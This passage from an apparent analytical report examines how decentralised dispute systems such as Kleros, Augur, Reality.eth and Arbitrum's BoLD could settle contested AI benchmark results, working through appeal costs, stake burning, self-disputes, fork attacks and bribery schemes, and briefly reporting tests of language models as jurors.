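After a set number of appeals, a case moves to the parent court, where more people have staked PNK. An attacker who holds 30% of the tokens in a small court on AI evaluations would probably hold a much smaller share in the General Court. But the jurors there may know less about the subject. Under the General Court's policy, they should uphold the lower ruling if they lack the necessary skills and see no evidence of an attack. An honest mistake by the specialised jurors would then probably stand, and so would a false ruling that an attacker obtained without leaving evidence.

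According to George, the General Court allows no further appeal once a case reaches 511 jurors. A case that starts with three jurors reaches that size in its eighth round. Each General Court round takes 14.5 days, so eight rounds take 116 days, which is slow for a dispute about a leaderboard but faster than Augur's longest disputes. At $20 a juror, someone who lost every round and kept appealing would pay about $60,500 for the appeals.

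Kleros also relies on a fork as a last defence, although the details depend on the version. Lesaege and colleagues describe a special forking vote after the last General Court appeal, whereas George says that under the current contracts the case ends there. According to Kleros's FAQ, if an attacker took control of the courts, the community would start a new version of PNK without the attacker's tokens and let the market choose between the two. In version 2, the developers plan a final round in which every token holder can vote and say whether they would want a fork if their side lost. They had only begun specifying the forking court in May 2026. George's forum proposal would also let holders join a fork only if enough others do, so that a reasonable disagreement need not split the community.

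### What Kleros has ruled on

Kleros has handled more than a thousand cases according to its FAQ, and more than 1,500 according to *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum*. Many concern entries in public lists, such as labels for blockchain addresses. The Curation Court had handled 508 disputes by the time of the yearly update, 235 of them in 2025. Kleros has also settled nearly 120 customer complaints for Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and three consumer and neighbourhood cases in a pilot supported by the Supreme Court of Mendoza in Argentina. The version 2 beta reached 100 cases in September 2025 (Kleros, 2025).

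George's figures for the Blockchain Non-Technical Court cover 356 cases, with 973 votes in the first round and 280 in the second. If the second-round juries had seven seats, there were at least 40 appeals, or roughly one for every nine cases.

George doesn't give a reversal rate, but we can work out an upper limit from the votes. When a later jury reverses the ruling of a full jury of three, at least two first-round votes end up on the losing side. Only 81 first-round votes did, so later juries reversed at most about 40 rulings, or 11%. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those 81 votes must have come from jurors who were outvoted two to one.

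In that court, 91.7% of first-round votes matched the final ruling, but only 77.9% of second-round votes did. People presumably appeal the harder cases. If 22% of ordinary jurors vote the wrong way in such cases, a party with 30% of the tokens would win a majority on a jury of fifteen about 36% of the time, compared with 5% if every ordinary juror voted correctly.

Agreement with the final ruling is also a poor measure of accuracy, because the final ruling may be wrong. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that jurors converge on the truth was still conjecture. George's figures don't measure the error rate either. A proper test would give jurors cases with known answers, such as deliberately altered benchmark scores, and count how often they ruled correctly.

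The best-documented attack happened during Doges on Trial, a 2018 pilot in which jurors decided whether disputed pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu from an internet meme. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* examines several attempts to bribe jurors. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* calculates that jurors would have lost PNK by voting the same way every time. Most juries were unanimous, and jurors on a unanimous jury win no deposits from one another. This is encouraging evidence that lazy voting is unprofitable, but whether a picture shows a dog is an unusually clear-cut question.

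### AI models on the jury

Kleros does not object in principle to jurors using AI. George thinks the typical juror in some courts may become a person who consults a model before making the final decision. George is more worried about bots that vote without considering the facts. In 2025, Kleros opened an Automated Curation Court with rules and fees designed for AI jurors. It has since published instructions that let AI agents submit and challenge list entries and fund appeals.

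Federico Ast, Kleros's founder, tested AI jurors with George Dean and Robert Dean, who sits on Kleros's supervisory board. They gave language models 99 of the Lemon cases and the decision rules the human jurors had followed, as they report in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human total. The totals don't show whether Claude and the human jurors sided with the same customers.

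The newer Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with its predecessor in 88 of the 99 cases. Ten of the 11 changes favoured Lemon, which raised the company's share of wins from 86% to 95%. If the jurors in a case all consulted the same model, a larger jury would repeat that model's leanings, because extra jurors help only when they make different mistakes.

The cases also show that lazy voting can be easy when one side usually wins. If human juries sided with Lemon about 86% of the time, a juror could match most rulings by always voting for the company. With p at 90%, the deposit would have to be about 20 times the fee to make that strategy unprofitable. A court for AI evaluations would have the same problem if nearly all the challenged scores turned out to be correct.

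In one case, the two versions of Claude disagreed over a charge of about $60 on a card that the customer hadn't used since 2022. Lemon had no authentication record linking the customer to the payment. The older version treated this as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer one agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but ruled for Lemon because the customer hadn't proved the claim. A court's policy on the burden of proof could matter just as much to the challenger who says that M was trained on the test questions, since the laboratory holds the training data.

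## What does burning part of the stake do, and what does it cost?

Kleros can leave β at zero because its jurors take their fees from the money the two sides put up. Someone who secretly paid for both sides of the three-jury case on model M would put in $2,320 and get $1,820 back, losing $500 to the jurors. Augur has no jurors to pay, so if it gave the whole losing stake to the winners, someone who funded both sides would get everything back.

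In a *self-dispute*, someone secretly funds both sides to delay a verdict or force a fork. Augur can't ban self-disputes, because one person can open any number of blockchain accounts. It can only make them expensive, which it does by burning part of the losing stake.

### Arguing with yourself for free

Suppose one person stakes on both Yes and No in the market on M and stops after the fourteenth bond. There are now 5,734 REP on Yes and 2,867 on No, so Yes wins. Without a burn, Augur moves the 2,867 REP from the person's No account to their Yes account. The person has paid some transaction fees and lost the use of about 8,600 REP for up to 14 weeks.

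A rival laboratory might do this to keep M's score in dispute while customers are choosing a supplier. A trader might do it to buy Yes shares at a discount from people who don't want to wait for their money. Someone who wants to delay a different Augur market could go further and force a fork, which suspends disputes in all other markets.

Doubling the bonds makes delay harder but doesn't make it costly. A newsletter explainer, also called *Augur*, describes a simpler design in which every new vote restarts the clock, so anyone could keep a market open indefinitely by staking 1 REP at the end of each week. With Augur's bonds, 20 weeks of delay takes more than 550,000 REP, which few people have. But a large holder who gets it all back loses only the interest. At 10% a year, that comes to about 1,060 REP as the bonds grow, or $930 at the June 2026 price of $0.88. The true cost is a little lower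 because, under the rules in *Augur*, all dispute stake earns a share of the trading fees for the week it is placed, even if it ends up on the losing side.

### From 50% to 40%

Version 1 of Augur had this gap. Under the rules in the 2018 edition of *Augur*, the losing stake went to the winners, and successful disputers earned a 50% return on their own stake. Version 2 burns 20% of the losing stake, which lowers that return to 40%.

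The developers gave no clear reason for the change. The version 2 white paper explains that they chose the bond sizes and the burn together so that successful disputers would earn 40%, but not why they gave up the 50%. The newsletter's author wasn't sure what the burn was for either.

The closest thing to a stated reason for the burn appears in CoinDesk's *Crypto Prediction Market Augur Is Gearing Up for Its First Major Upgrade* (2018). The plans for version 2 included a fix for a delaying tactic in which someone with enough tokens could hold up a market "without losing much money". CoinDesk doesn't mention a burn, but a self-dispute fits the description, and the burn is what makes a self-dispute cost money in version 2. Developers working on a successor to Augur have since been more explicit, listing a cost for backing several sides at once as one requirement of a good escalation game.

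### The general case

The white paper covers only a burn of 20%, but Augur's two-to-one rule is enough to work out the effect of any other. Let L be the losing stake. The winning stake is then 2L, and the total is 3L. Augur burns βL and divides the remaining (1 − β)L among the winners, so their return is

(1 − β)L / 2L = (1 − β)/2

Someone who owns the stakes on both sides gets back everything except the burn, βL, which is β/3 of all the REP locked in the dispute.

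| Burn share β | Winners' return | Self-disputer's loss, as a share of REP locked | Loss from forcing a fork alone (REP) | Chance of winning an honest challenger needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 | 66.7% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 6.7% | 36,700 | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16.7% | 91,750 | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 183,501 | 100% |

In a dispute between two separate parties, the loser forfeits L whatever β is. The burn comes entirely out of the winner's reward, so it costs an attacker something only if the attacker also owns some of the winning stake. A higher β therefore makes self-disputes more expensive, but it also reduces the reward for people who correct false answers.

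Nobody receives the burned REP, but everyone who still holds REP gains slightly, because each remaining token now carries a larger share of Augur's future fees. CoinDesk reported that Augur's developers once planned to spend reporters' fees on buying and destroying REP, which they described as a way of paying all holders equally. A self-disputer therefore gets some of the burn back through their other REP. The fraction they recover is roughly their share of the supply, so it hardly matters for someone with 5% but is substantial for someone with 30%.

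### How much does a delay cost?

A self-disputer can extend the dispute by up to a week with each bond they fill, if they wait until the end of every round. The table assumes the minimum first stake of 0.35 REP, a price of $0.88 per REP and no interference from anyone else.

| Bonds filled | Longest delay | REP locked | REP burned | Value burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 weeks | 17 | 1.1 | $1 |
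| 10 | 10 weeks | 538 | 36 | $32 |
| 14 | 14 weeks | 8,602 | 573 | $505 |
| 19 | 19 weeks | 275,251 | 18,350 | $16,100 |

A ten-week delay costs $32 plus transaction fees. A trader who used that time to buy 1,000 Yes shares at 0.95 DAI each would make 50 DAI when each share later paid 1 DAI. The burn is a meaningful deterrent only in the last few rounds, when the bonds are large.

Raising β would not help much. Even if Augur burned the whole losing stake, ten weeks would cost only $158. A larger first stake would help more. If the minimum were 3.5 REP, every figure in the last three columns would be ten times higher, and a dispute would reach a fork by round 17 instead of round 20. Market creators would have to put up about $3 in REP instead of 31 cents, but that seems a small price.

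Honest holders can shorten the delay by filling the next bond immediately whenever the false answer is in the lead, instead of leaving the self-disputer to fill it at the end of the week. Ten bonds then cause a delay of only five weeks, and the attacker loses the full losing stake of 179 REP, or $158. But the first honest holder to step in would stake 1.05 REP and earn 0.42 REP, about 37 cents. That may not cover the transaction fee, so a cheap delay could go on for some time before anyone found it worth stopping.

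### Forcing a fork alone

A self-disputer has to fill all 20 bonds to force a fork. This takes 550,503 REP, or 5% of the supply, with 183,501 of it on the losing side. At $0.88 per REP, the whole amount is worth $484,000.

A self-disputer loses the same amount in an Augur fork, even though Augur burns nothing. Suppose Yes is true and the self-disputer has 367,002 REP on Yes. In the Yes universe this becomes 513,803 REP, because Augur adds the 40% bonus in new tokens. If the No version of REP is worthless, the self-disputer has a net loss of 36,700 REP, exactly a fifth of the losing stake. This loss is 0.33% of the supply, or about $32,000.

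The dollar figure depends on the token price used. Staking Rewards' *AUGUR Staking* lists the post-fork Yes token at $0.89, which gives almost the same result. CoinMarketCap lists REP at $0.59, which would reduce the cost to about $21,600, but it shows no trading at that price.

Before version 2 launched, Augur's developers estimated that triggering a fork would require locking up about $9.1 million (550,000 REP at $16.50 each). Someone who disputed only against themselves would have lost about $606,000 of that. The fall in REP's price has since cut this loss by about 95%, so burning the same share of the stake now gives far less protection.

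In an ordinary dispute, the last answer to fill a bond wins if nobody objects, so a self-disputer can always finish with two thirds of their REP on the winning side. But in a fork, the other holders choose the winner. If the last bond supports the false answer, the self-disputer loses 367,002 REP and earns a bonus on only 183,501, for a net loss of about 293,600 REP, or $258,000. They can avoid this by creating the market, naming themselves as the designated reporter and reporting the truth, so that the true answer gets the even-numbered bonds, including the twentieth.

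Because so little REP is traded, the cheap version of this attack is mainly open to people who already own a lot of REP, as is the defence in the Moon Fork.

Self-disputers might even profit from a fork. REP that its owners fail to migrate no longer earns fees, so everyone else gets a larger share of future fees. A self-disputer starts with 5.0% of all REP and ends up with the same share if about 6.3% of the total supply is left unmigrated. If more is left, and REP as a whole keeps its value, the self-disputer profits. The market may already have discounted tokens whose owners have disappeared, which would reduce the gain.

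This may help explain why REP rose more than 50% in a week amid news that the Moon Fork would go ahead, as Omelchenko reported. Traders may have expected inactive holders to lose their tokens, which was one of Zoltu's aims, though the rise may also have been ordinary speculation. Because the Moon Fork has already removed inactive holders, a second forced fork would bring less of this benefit.

### When honest holders join in

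The $32,000 figure assumes that nobody else stakes on the true answer. But the true side earns 40%, so other holders have a good reason to take as much of it as they can. If they supply a fraction h of the winning stake, the attacker's loss rises to

L × [β + h(1 − β)]

| Share of the winning stake from honest holders | REP the attacker must lock up | Attacker's loss with a 20% burn | Attacker's loss with no burn |
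|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550,503 | 36,700 | 0 |
| Half | 367,002 | 110,101 | 91,750 |
| All | 183,501 | 183,501 | 183,501 |

If honest holders fill every bond on the true side, the attacker loses 183,501 REP, or about $161,000. The burn adds nothing to that loss and only reduces what the defenders earn. When nobody else posts a bond, the burn sets a minimum on what the attacker loses.

An attacker also needs less money when honest participants help, because the attacker then has to fund only one side. In Zoltu's attack, the volunteers were in effect paying the defenders to take part. Omelchenko puts the attack's cost at about 200,000 REP, which is nearly the whole losing stake and more than five times what a lone self-disputer would lose.

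A self-disputer would try to keep honest holders out by filling the entire bond on the true answer as soon as a round opens. Only holders who already have REP in reserve behind that answer would get in first. The cost of a self-dispute therefore depends partly on how much REP honest holders are willing to leave in reserve before anything suspicious has happened in the market.

### How sure does an honest challenger need to be?

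A challenger who stakes 100 REP and has a chance q of winning breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

q × 100 × (1 − β)/2 = (1 − q) × 100

This gives q = 2/(3 − β). Without a burn, challenging is profitable on average if the challenger's chance of winning is above 67%. That threshold rises to 71% with Augur's 20% burn and 80% with a 50% burn. If Augur burned the whole losing stake, even a challenger certain to win would earn nothing.

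The increase from 67% to 71% takes away much of the profit for anyone who has real doubts. Suppose the challenger in the dispute over M thinks there is a 75% chance that the final ruling will be No. On a stake of 100 REP, they can expect to make 12.5 REP without a burn, but only 5 REP with Augur's burn. With a 50% burn, they can expect to lose 6.25 REP, so they would do better to stay out.

These figures leave out the cost of investigating. If re-running the benchmark and documenting the fault costs $5,000, a challenger who is then certain to win must stake at least $10,000 to recover that cost without a burn, and $12,500 with one. Augur's early bonds are far smaller. Someone who overturns the laboratory's first report stakes 0.70 REP and earns about 25 cents if the laboratory gives up. The challenger earns more only if the laboratory keeps disputing, and a laboratory that knows it is wrong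 has good reason to stop.

A dispute between two honest parties makes financial sense only if each believes its chance of winning is at least the break-even figure, which is 71% with Augur's 20% burn. One side must therefore put the chance of a No verdict at 71% or more and the other at 29% or less, a gap of about 43 percentage points. The minimum gap is 33 points without a burn and 60 points with a 50% burn. If two experts put the chance of a No verdict at 60% and 40%, they would have no financial reason to stake against each other under any of these rules.

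A higher burn is useful if it keeps trivial disagreements out of the system. But it also protects the first answer, because anyone who disagrees has to act. If the laboratory's score for M is probably wrong but the proof is incomplete, a higher burn makes the score more likely to go unchallenged.

Someone with an outside interest doesn't face the same limit. A trader with thousands of Yes shares may dispute a No verdict with a 30% chance of winning, because the shares would pay far more than the REP at risk if the verdict became Yes. The burn discourages the trader much less than honest people who have nothing to gain except the 40%.

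### Who pays if a false answer wins?

If Yes is false but wins after 14 bonds, the honest holders who staked on No lose all 2,867 REP they staked, with or without a burn. The burn takes 573 REP from the winners' share, so those who backed the false answer profit by 2,294 REP instead of 2,867.

The burn therefore makes successful lying a little less profitable but doesn't compensate the honest losers. Any benefit goes to all REP holders, including those who ignored the dispute and those who backed the false answer. At $0.88, the liars lose about $500 of their reward, and winnings from a large bet on the market could easily cover that. The burn also does little to stop someone who owns enough REP to decide a fork, or who can bribe the people who do.

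When a question is ambiguous, both sides may stake in good faith. One of them still has to lose, and the burn leaves the two together poorer by a fifth of the losing stake. People who often dispute unclear evaluation results would regularly lose money to token holders who never take part in disputes.

### A much smaller charge at Reality.eth

Reality.eth, another oracle in which people answer questions by posting bonds, deducts less. Each new answer needs a bond at least twice as large as the previous one, and when people claim their winnings, the contract withholds 2.5% of every bond except the final one.

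Because the bonds double, the overtaken ones make up nearly half of the total, so a self-disputer loses about 1.25% of everything they put up, compared with 6.7% in Augur. Honest challengers lose very little to the burn. Someone who posts 200 against a false bond of 100 and wins makes a profit of 97.5, a return of nearly 49%. They need about a 67.2% chance of winning to break even.

The smaller charge of 2.5% suits a system where honest users are likely to notice a false answer quickly, because the attacker then loses whole bonds and the charge hardly matters. If nobody notices, delaying a result costs the attacker less than it would in Augur for the same amount of capital. The amount charged can still be larger in practice, because whoever asks the question on Reality.eth can require a minimum bond. A sensible minimum may matter more than the percentage.

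### Disputes about computations

Burning makes less sense when a contract can check the answer itself. Some networks process transactions away from a main blockchain such as Ethereum and post only the results to it. If someone disputes a result, a contract on the main chain can narrow the disagreement to a single step of the calculation and check that step. An honest participant who does the calculation correctly and meets the deadlines will win, so there is little doubt about q.

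The designers of these systems worry more about whether honest participants can afford to defend correct results. Base's *Bond incentives*, which describes the dispute game of a network built on Ethereum, argues that honest players could not afford to take part if they were not rewarded with bonds. They pay to check results and to make each move in the dispute. Cartesi, which also runs dispute tournaments over computations, gives the remaining bonds to whoever submitted the winning result, covering the winner's costs and adding a reward from the eliminated players.

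Under such rules, someone who enters both a true and a false result could recover much of the false one's bond, as in version 1 of Augur. But they can't change the verdict, and the false entry can still lose to other honest players. They can delay the verdict, though designers can limit the delay by restricting the number and length of the rounds.

*BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) does this with a tournament. People who posted conflicting results first compete until one result is left, and its supporter must then answer all the remaining challengers. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) applies the idea to moving bitcoin between networks. Winners in its first phase receive a reward from the loser's bond, and every round has a time limit. The honest player uses rewards from earlier rounds to pay for more disputes in the next, so they can start with a small fixed amount of capital however many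 attackers there are. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of challengers.

In this setting, a burn intended to discourage delay would slow the honest player down. Suppose the player starts with enough for one bond, every dispute needs a bond of the same size, and the winner collects the loser's entire bond. The player can beat one challenger in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, beating 100 challengers in seven rounds. If the contract burned 20% of each losing bond, this would take nine rounds. If it burned the whole bond, the player could never afford more than one dispute at a time and would need 100 rounds.

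The Arbitrum network also runs on top of Ethereum and uses a protocol called BoLD. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes*, anyone who proposes a result has to post a bond in Ethereum's currency, and anyone can post a bond to dispute an invalid result. When the contract in *BoLD* (2024) determines a winner, it returns some stakes and confiscates others, and a corrupt party can lose part or all of its stake. Confiscated money doesn't have to be burned. If it goes to a public treasury, a self-disputer loses as much as they would with β at 1, but the network can still use the money to pay honest participants for their work. If it goes to the winner, the self-disputer may just be moving money between two accounts.

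## Can someone with enough money still buy the verdict?

A burn makes it expensive to secretly fund both sides of a dispute, but some attackers want a false answer to win. They can take the dispute to a fork and either outvote everyone else, if they have enough REP, or pay other REP holders to choose the false answer. Augur burns nothing in a fork, so its protection against both attacks comes from the value of REP.

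### The price of winning a fork

Suppose the true answer in the market on model M is No and an attacker wants Yes. To win the fork, the attacker must move more REP into the Yes universe than everyone else moves into the No universe. The developers of *Augur* compare the cost of doing this with the most the attacker could gain. The attack is unprofitable if

I_a + I_p < (P − P_f) × S × M

where

- I_a is the money held in all of Augur's unfinished markets (its "native open interest")
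- I_p is the money in bets elsewhere that copy Augur's results without paying its fees ("parasitic open interest")
- P is the price of one REP before the attack
- P_f is the price of one REP in the false universe
- S is the fraction of all REP that holders move to the true universe
- M is the total number of REP.

The right-hand side is the attacker's loss. The attacker has to move at least S × M tokens to the false universe, where each token's price falls from P to P_f. If S is above one half, the attack is impossible, because there isn't enough REP left to outvote the true side.

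The left-hand side covers every market because they all follow the winning universe. An attacker with most of the REP there could settle the other markets falsely too. To take all the money, the attacker would have to own every share of the answers they made win, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

To get a usable rule, the developers assume that false REP is worthless (P_f = 0), that about half of all REP reaches the true universe, and that parasitic bets add up to at most half of Augur's own. The condition becomes 1.5 × I_a < 0.5 × P × M, so the total value of REP must be more than three times the money in Augur's markets. Augur's target is five times, which lets the money in its markets suddenly grow by two thirds without making an attack profitable.

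All REP was worth a total of $9.72 million on 5 June 2026. Under the developers' assumptions, winning a fork would cost $4.86 million, and Augur could safely hold up to $3.24 million in its markets. If REP must be worth five times the money in those markets, which is the target, the limit falls to $1.94 million. The next table shows how the cost of an attack changes under less favourable assumptions.

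| Share of REP reaching the true universe | Attack cost if false REP is worthless | Attack cost if false REP keeps half its price |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | $4.86 million | $2.43 million |
| 30% | $2.92 million | $1.46 million |
| 20% | $1.94 million | $0.97 million |
| 10% | $0.97 million | $0.49 million |

If only 20% of REP reaches the true universe, its total value must be at least 7.5 times the money in the markets, so the target of five times would be too low.

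These costs assume the attacker buys every token at the current market price. Half the supply equals more than a year of trading at June's volume, so an outsider's purchases would raise the price long before they had bought that much. Someone who already owns the tokens doesn't have this problem.

### Raising fees to stay safe

If REP is worth too little compared with the money in the markets, Augur raises the fee that traders pay when they collect their money. The fee starts at 1%. Each week, Augur multiplies the fee by REP's target value divided by its actual value, and keeps the result between 0.01% and 33.3%. Higher fees should make REP more attractive to own and discourage people from putting more money into the markets.

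Suppose the markets hold $4 million, so the target value of REP is $20 million. If nothing else changes, the fee rises from 1% to 2.1% in the first week, then to 4.2%, 8.7% and 17.9% over the next three, and reaches the maximum in the fifth. Few traders would accept that, and many would go to cheaper sites, including those that copy Augur's results. This would increase I_p and reduce the fees that give REP its value.

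The developers recognise the danger from such sites and say the problem may have no solution. They also concede that nobody can know the size of I_p, so "one can never be objectively certain" that Augur is safe from a profit-seeking attacker. They add that the same is true of any public oracle, including one run by a single company.

### Gains that no one can measure

The formula counts only money in bets, but a laboratory could gain from a verdict in other ways. Suppose the Augur market on M holds $100,000, copycat bets add another $50,000, and Augur has few other markets. A $4.86 million attack would then cost far more than the laboratory could win from bets. But suppose a customer has also agreed to a $50 million order if Augur confirms that M scored at least 80%. If half of that order is profit, the laboratory could buy the verdict and still come out about $20 million ahead.

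Augur's contracts can count only the money they hold, not the customer's order, a bonus that depends on the score, or shares whose price might rise with it. The formula therefore can't show that a verdict is safe from someone with an outside interest. Augur could raise fees or reject the market if the $50 million order were known, but the laboratory has no reason to disclose it.

If the laboratory as a whole were worth $1.75 trillion, the $4.86 million attack would cost about one part in 360,000 of that. This comparison doesn't suggest that any laboratory has tried to buy a verdict.

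In practice, a large laboratory that bought a verdict would risk lawsuits and its reputation, and a fork is a very public way to cheat. Investors would also have little reason to care about a verdict from a system they knew was so cheap to attack. The danger is greatest when a contract makes the verdict binding whether or not anyone believes it, as in the customer's order example.

Outvoting has already worked on a smaller scale elsewhere. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, someone who held more than 25% of the voting tokens for UMA, the oracle Polymarket used, forced a false result on $7 million in bets.

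### Would a bigger currency help?

One response is to have voters stake something far more valuable than a small project's own token. The forum proposal *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets* would use ETH, Ethereum's main currency. Two randomly drawn panels would vote separately, and a third would vote if they disagreed.

The proposal's example is a $10 million market with 10,000 honest voters who have an average of 5 ETH each. An attacker would need about 22,400 ETH, then worth $52 million, split into accounts of 1 ETH each. The proposer estimated that this attacker would risk $8 million in penalties to gain $5 million, so the attack doesn't seem worth the risk.

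A reply in the same thread identified serious problems with this estimate. The $52 million is only locked up, so a successful attacker gets it back. Attackers can also work out their share of the votes beforehand and wait until they are likely to win. Honest voters would then be in the minority, so the system would fine them and give the fines to the attacker. The reply put this gain at $17.25 million, or 15% of everything the honest voters had staked.

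That figure is too high, because only voters drawn for a panel can be fined. At the average stake, two panels of the maximum 2,000 people could together lose at most about $7 million. But the same limit applies to the attacker's penalties, so the $8 million estimate of the attacker's risk is also too high.

The proposer agreed that paying the fines to the attacker was a problem and suggested sending them to a treasury instead. Burning them would also remove that part of the attacker's reward, but the attacker would still keep the $5 million from the market and any gain outside it. The proposer also acknowledged that nobody has a reliable way to check how much money in outside applications depends on a result.

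### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Bribing voters can be much cheaper than buying tokens. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that the briber pays only if the attack fails. P is a voter's normal reward, not the price of REP, and epsilon is a small amount added to that reward.

Suppose the true answer is No, and each voter on M earns $20 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The laboratory promises $21 to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins. It locks the money in a smart contract so that voters know it can't back out.

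| Your vote | Majority vote | Payment without the bribe | Payment with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (true) | No | $20 | $20 |
| Yes (false) | No | $0 | $21 |
| No (true) | Yes | $0 | $0 |
| Yes (false) | Yes | $20 | $20 |

A voter normally does best by following the majority, but the bribe makes Yes the better choice whatever the others do. If all the voters reason this way, Yes wins, the system pays them their usual $20, and the laboratory gets its money back.

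Ordinary bribes cost the briber money when they succeed. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) studied two kinds in blockchains whose operators put up deposits. In one, the briber pays anyone who follows instructions, and in the other, the briber pays them only if the attack succeeds. Miller's version pays only if the attack fails, so voters don't have to believe that it will work.

*Accord* repeats the usual argument for Schelling points, that voters guessing one another's answers to an objective question will settle on the true one. The bribe undermines this argument because it changes how voters should expect one another to vote, even when everyone knows the truth.

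### What deposits and burning do to the bribe

Sztorc responded by proposing that voters put up large deposits, with the minority losing more the closer the vote is. The bribe must then cover the lost deposit as well as the missed reward. Buterin pointed out that a successful attack still costs the briber nothing, but the briber has to show that they could afford to pay.

We can estimate the amount for a Kleros jury of fifteen whose ruling is final, using the earlier figures of a $20 fee and a $70 deposit. Suppose eight jurors vote No and seven vote Yes. A Yes voter who switched to No would earn $80, because nine winners would share $300 in fees and six lost deposits. A juror who stays with Yes loses the $70 deposit, so the bribe must be slightly above $150. At most seven jurors can vote Yes and still lose, so the briber has to lock up about $1,050.

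The same calculation for Kleros's largest jury, 511 people, gives a bribe of about $179 each and a total of roughly $46,000. The briber loses this money only if the attack fails by the narrowest margin, which is a small risk for a laboratory with a $50 million order at stake.

Burning lost deposits can discourage self-disputes, but it would also make these bribes cheaper, because honest jurors would receive less for being right. With a 20% burn, the bribe needed for the jury of fifteen would fall from $150 to about $141. If Kleros burned the deposits entirely, $103 would be enough.

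These calculations assume that all jurors hear about the bribe, trust the contract and care only about money. Some would vote honestly anyway. Buterin noted that Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because enough of the people running it aren't purely selfish. But a system that relies on people acting honestly against their financial interest needs a different justification from one that relies on profit.

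### Can the other side outbid the briber?

If the laboratory bribes voters to choose Yes, someone whom a false verdict would harm could bribe them to choose No. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* examines this contest, in which the winner pays nothing and the loser may owe money to nearly half of the voters. A laboratory that doesn't know how rich its opponents are would take a serious risk.

The post suggests that jurors would choose the side offering the higher bribe with probability H/(H + L), where H and L are the higher and lower bribes. If the laboratory offers $150 and a rival offers $100, each juror would side with the laboratory 60% of the time. This formula can't be right for a large jury. If each of 511 jurors had a 60% chance of voting Yes, Yes would almost certainly win, and each juror would do better by voting No to collect the rival's $100. The votes would have to be much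 closer to an even split, which would make losing the contest very expensive.

Counter-bribes may therefore deter a cautious attacker, but they favour whoever has more money. The challenger on M might be an academic with no financial interest in the verdict. Customers misled by the score might each lose too little to organise a response, even if their combined losses were large. A rival laboratory could afford a counter-bribe, but it would be protecting its own interests, which might favour the false answer in the next dispute.

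A reply to the post mentions an older contest of this kind, the takeover battle in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*. One company made shareholders a conditional offer that worked much like Miller's bribe, and the other responded with its own.

### Appeals and hidden votes

Appeals make bribing a jury harder because a later jury can reverse the result. Suppose fourteen of the fifteen jurors take the bribe and vote Yes, but the next jury rules No. The one honest juror then collects $300 in fees and fourteen lost deposits, a total of $1,280. The bribe would have to exceed $1,350 to compete with that.

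The same reply in the bidding-war thread describes a related defence for systems where the winners split a fixed total. Voters may try to force an appeal, hoping the attacker can't afford to bribe the larger jury. If the attacker runs out of money and loses, those who voted for the false answer in the earlier round collect their bribes.

But the honest juror gets the $1,280 only if the later jury resists the bribe. Buterin saw this weakness in any scheme where each round decides who deserved payment in the previous one. If voters expect the attacker to control some future round, they have reason to cooperate with the attacker now. In Kleros, if an attacker can credibly bribe the final jury, earlier juries have much less reason to refuse a bribe.

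Hiding votes does even less to prevent bribery. The hash-and-reveal method keeps votes secret only until voting closes, so the laboratory can pay after the votes are revealed. A blog post from the Ethereum Foundation explains that voters can also prove their choice early by showing the briber the answer and the random number behind their hash, and locking up money that they lose if they change their vote.

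The same post proposes making such disclosures financially risky. After voters commit to their answers, anyone could bet that a particular person will choose Yes more often than voters in general. If 10% of all voters choose Yes, a correct $100 bet takes $90 from the target, while a wrong one costs the bettor $10. Anyone who told a briber how they voted would risk losing money to that briber, who could bet anonymously.

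This could break up small conspiracies, but it wouldn't stop Miller's bribe from spreading to everyone. If 95% of voters choose Yes, a correct bet takes only $5 from its target. The scheme also lets people expose others to unwanted bets, which could lead to blackmail, according to the post.

### Why a fork is harder to bribe

In an ordinary vote, a false verdict lowers the value of everyone's tokens, including those of honest voters. A small holder bears little of that harm and is unlikely to change the result, so a small bribe may be enough to buy their vote. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* makes this argument about miners, who run blockchains such as Bitcoin. Spreading power among many small miners can make it cheaper to bribe a majority.

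Giving small holders extra voting power can also make bribery cheaper. The ETH proposal makes each person's vote proportional to the square root of their stake, to limit the influence of large owners. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) shows that this kind of rule can lower the cost of bribery if many small voters care no more about the outcome than before.

In a fork, token holders who choose the false answer bear the loss. Suppose REP is worth $0.88 and the laboratory promises $0.89 for every token moved to Yes, the false answer, but only if No wins. If Yes wins, the laboratory pays nothing, and those who took the offer hold Yes tokens. If the developers are right about false universes, those tokens will be worthless, while No tokens will keep their value. Holders should therefore refuse the offer unless the laboratory also pays when Yes wins, which could cost it about $4.9 million.

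This protection disappears if holders expect traders to stay in whichever universe wins. The Yes tokens would then be worth about $0.88 after a successful attack, and the bribe would again cost nothing. This is a real possibility for model M, because many traders wouldn't know which universe was false.

In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) argued that voting systems need something like a fork. If 80% of voters choose B, the software can't determine whether B is true or the voters have taken bribes. People outside the system often can, and after a fork they can decide which version to use.

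In Buterin's design, a voter who disagrees with the majority can put down a large deposit to force a split. If the normal reward is $20, a voter who correctly challenges a false majority would gain $1,100. Buterin argued that this makes truthful voting the only stable outcome, provided that users quickly abandon the false version.

Buterin also saw that some users wouldn't know which answer was correct and that automatic programs couldn't judge, so he suggested that programs follow the version whose token had the higher price. An attacker could raise the price of the false token for a while, but would have to keep outbidding everyone else and would eventually be left holding nearly worthless tokens. For a token as thinly traded as REP, keeping the price up long enough to collect on a contract might not cost much.

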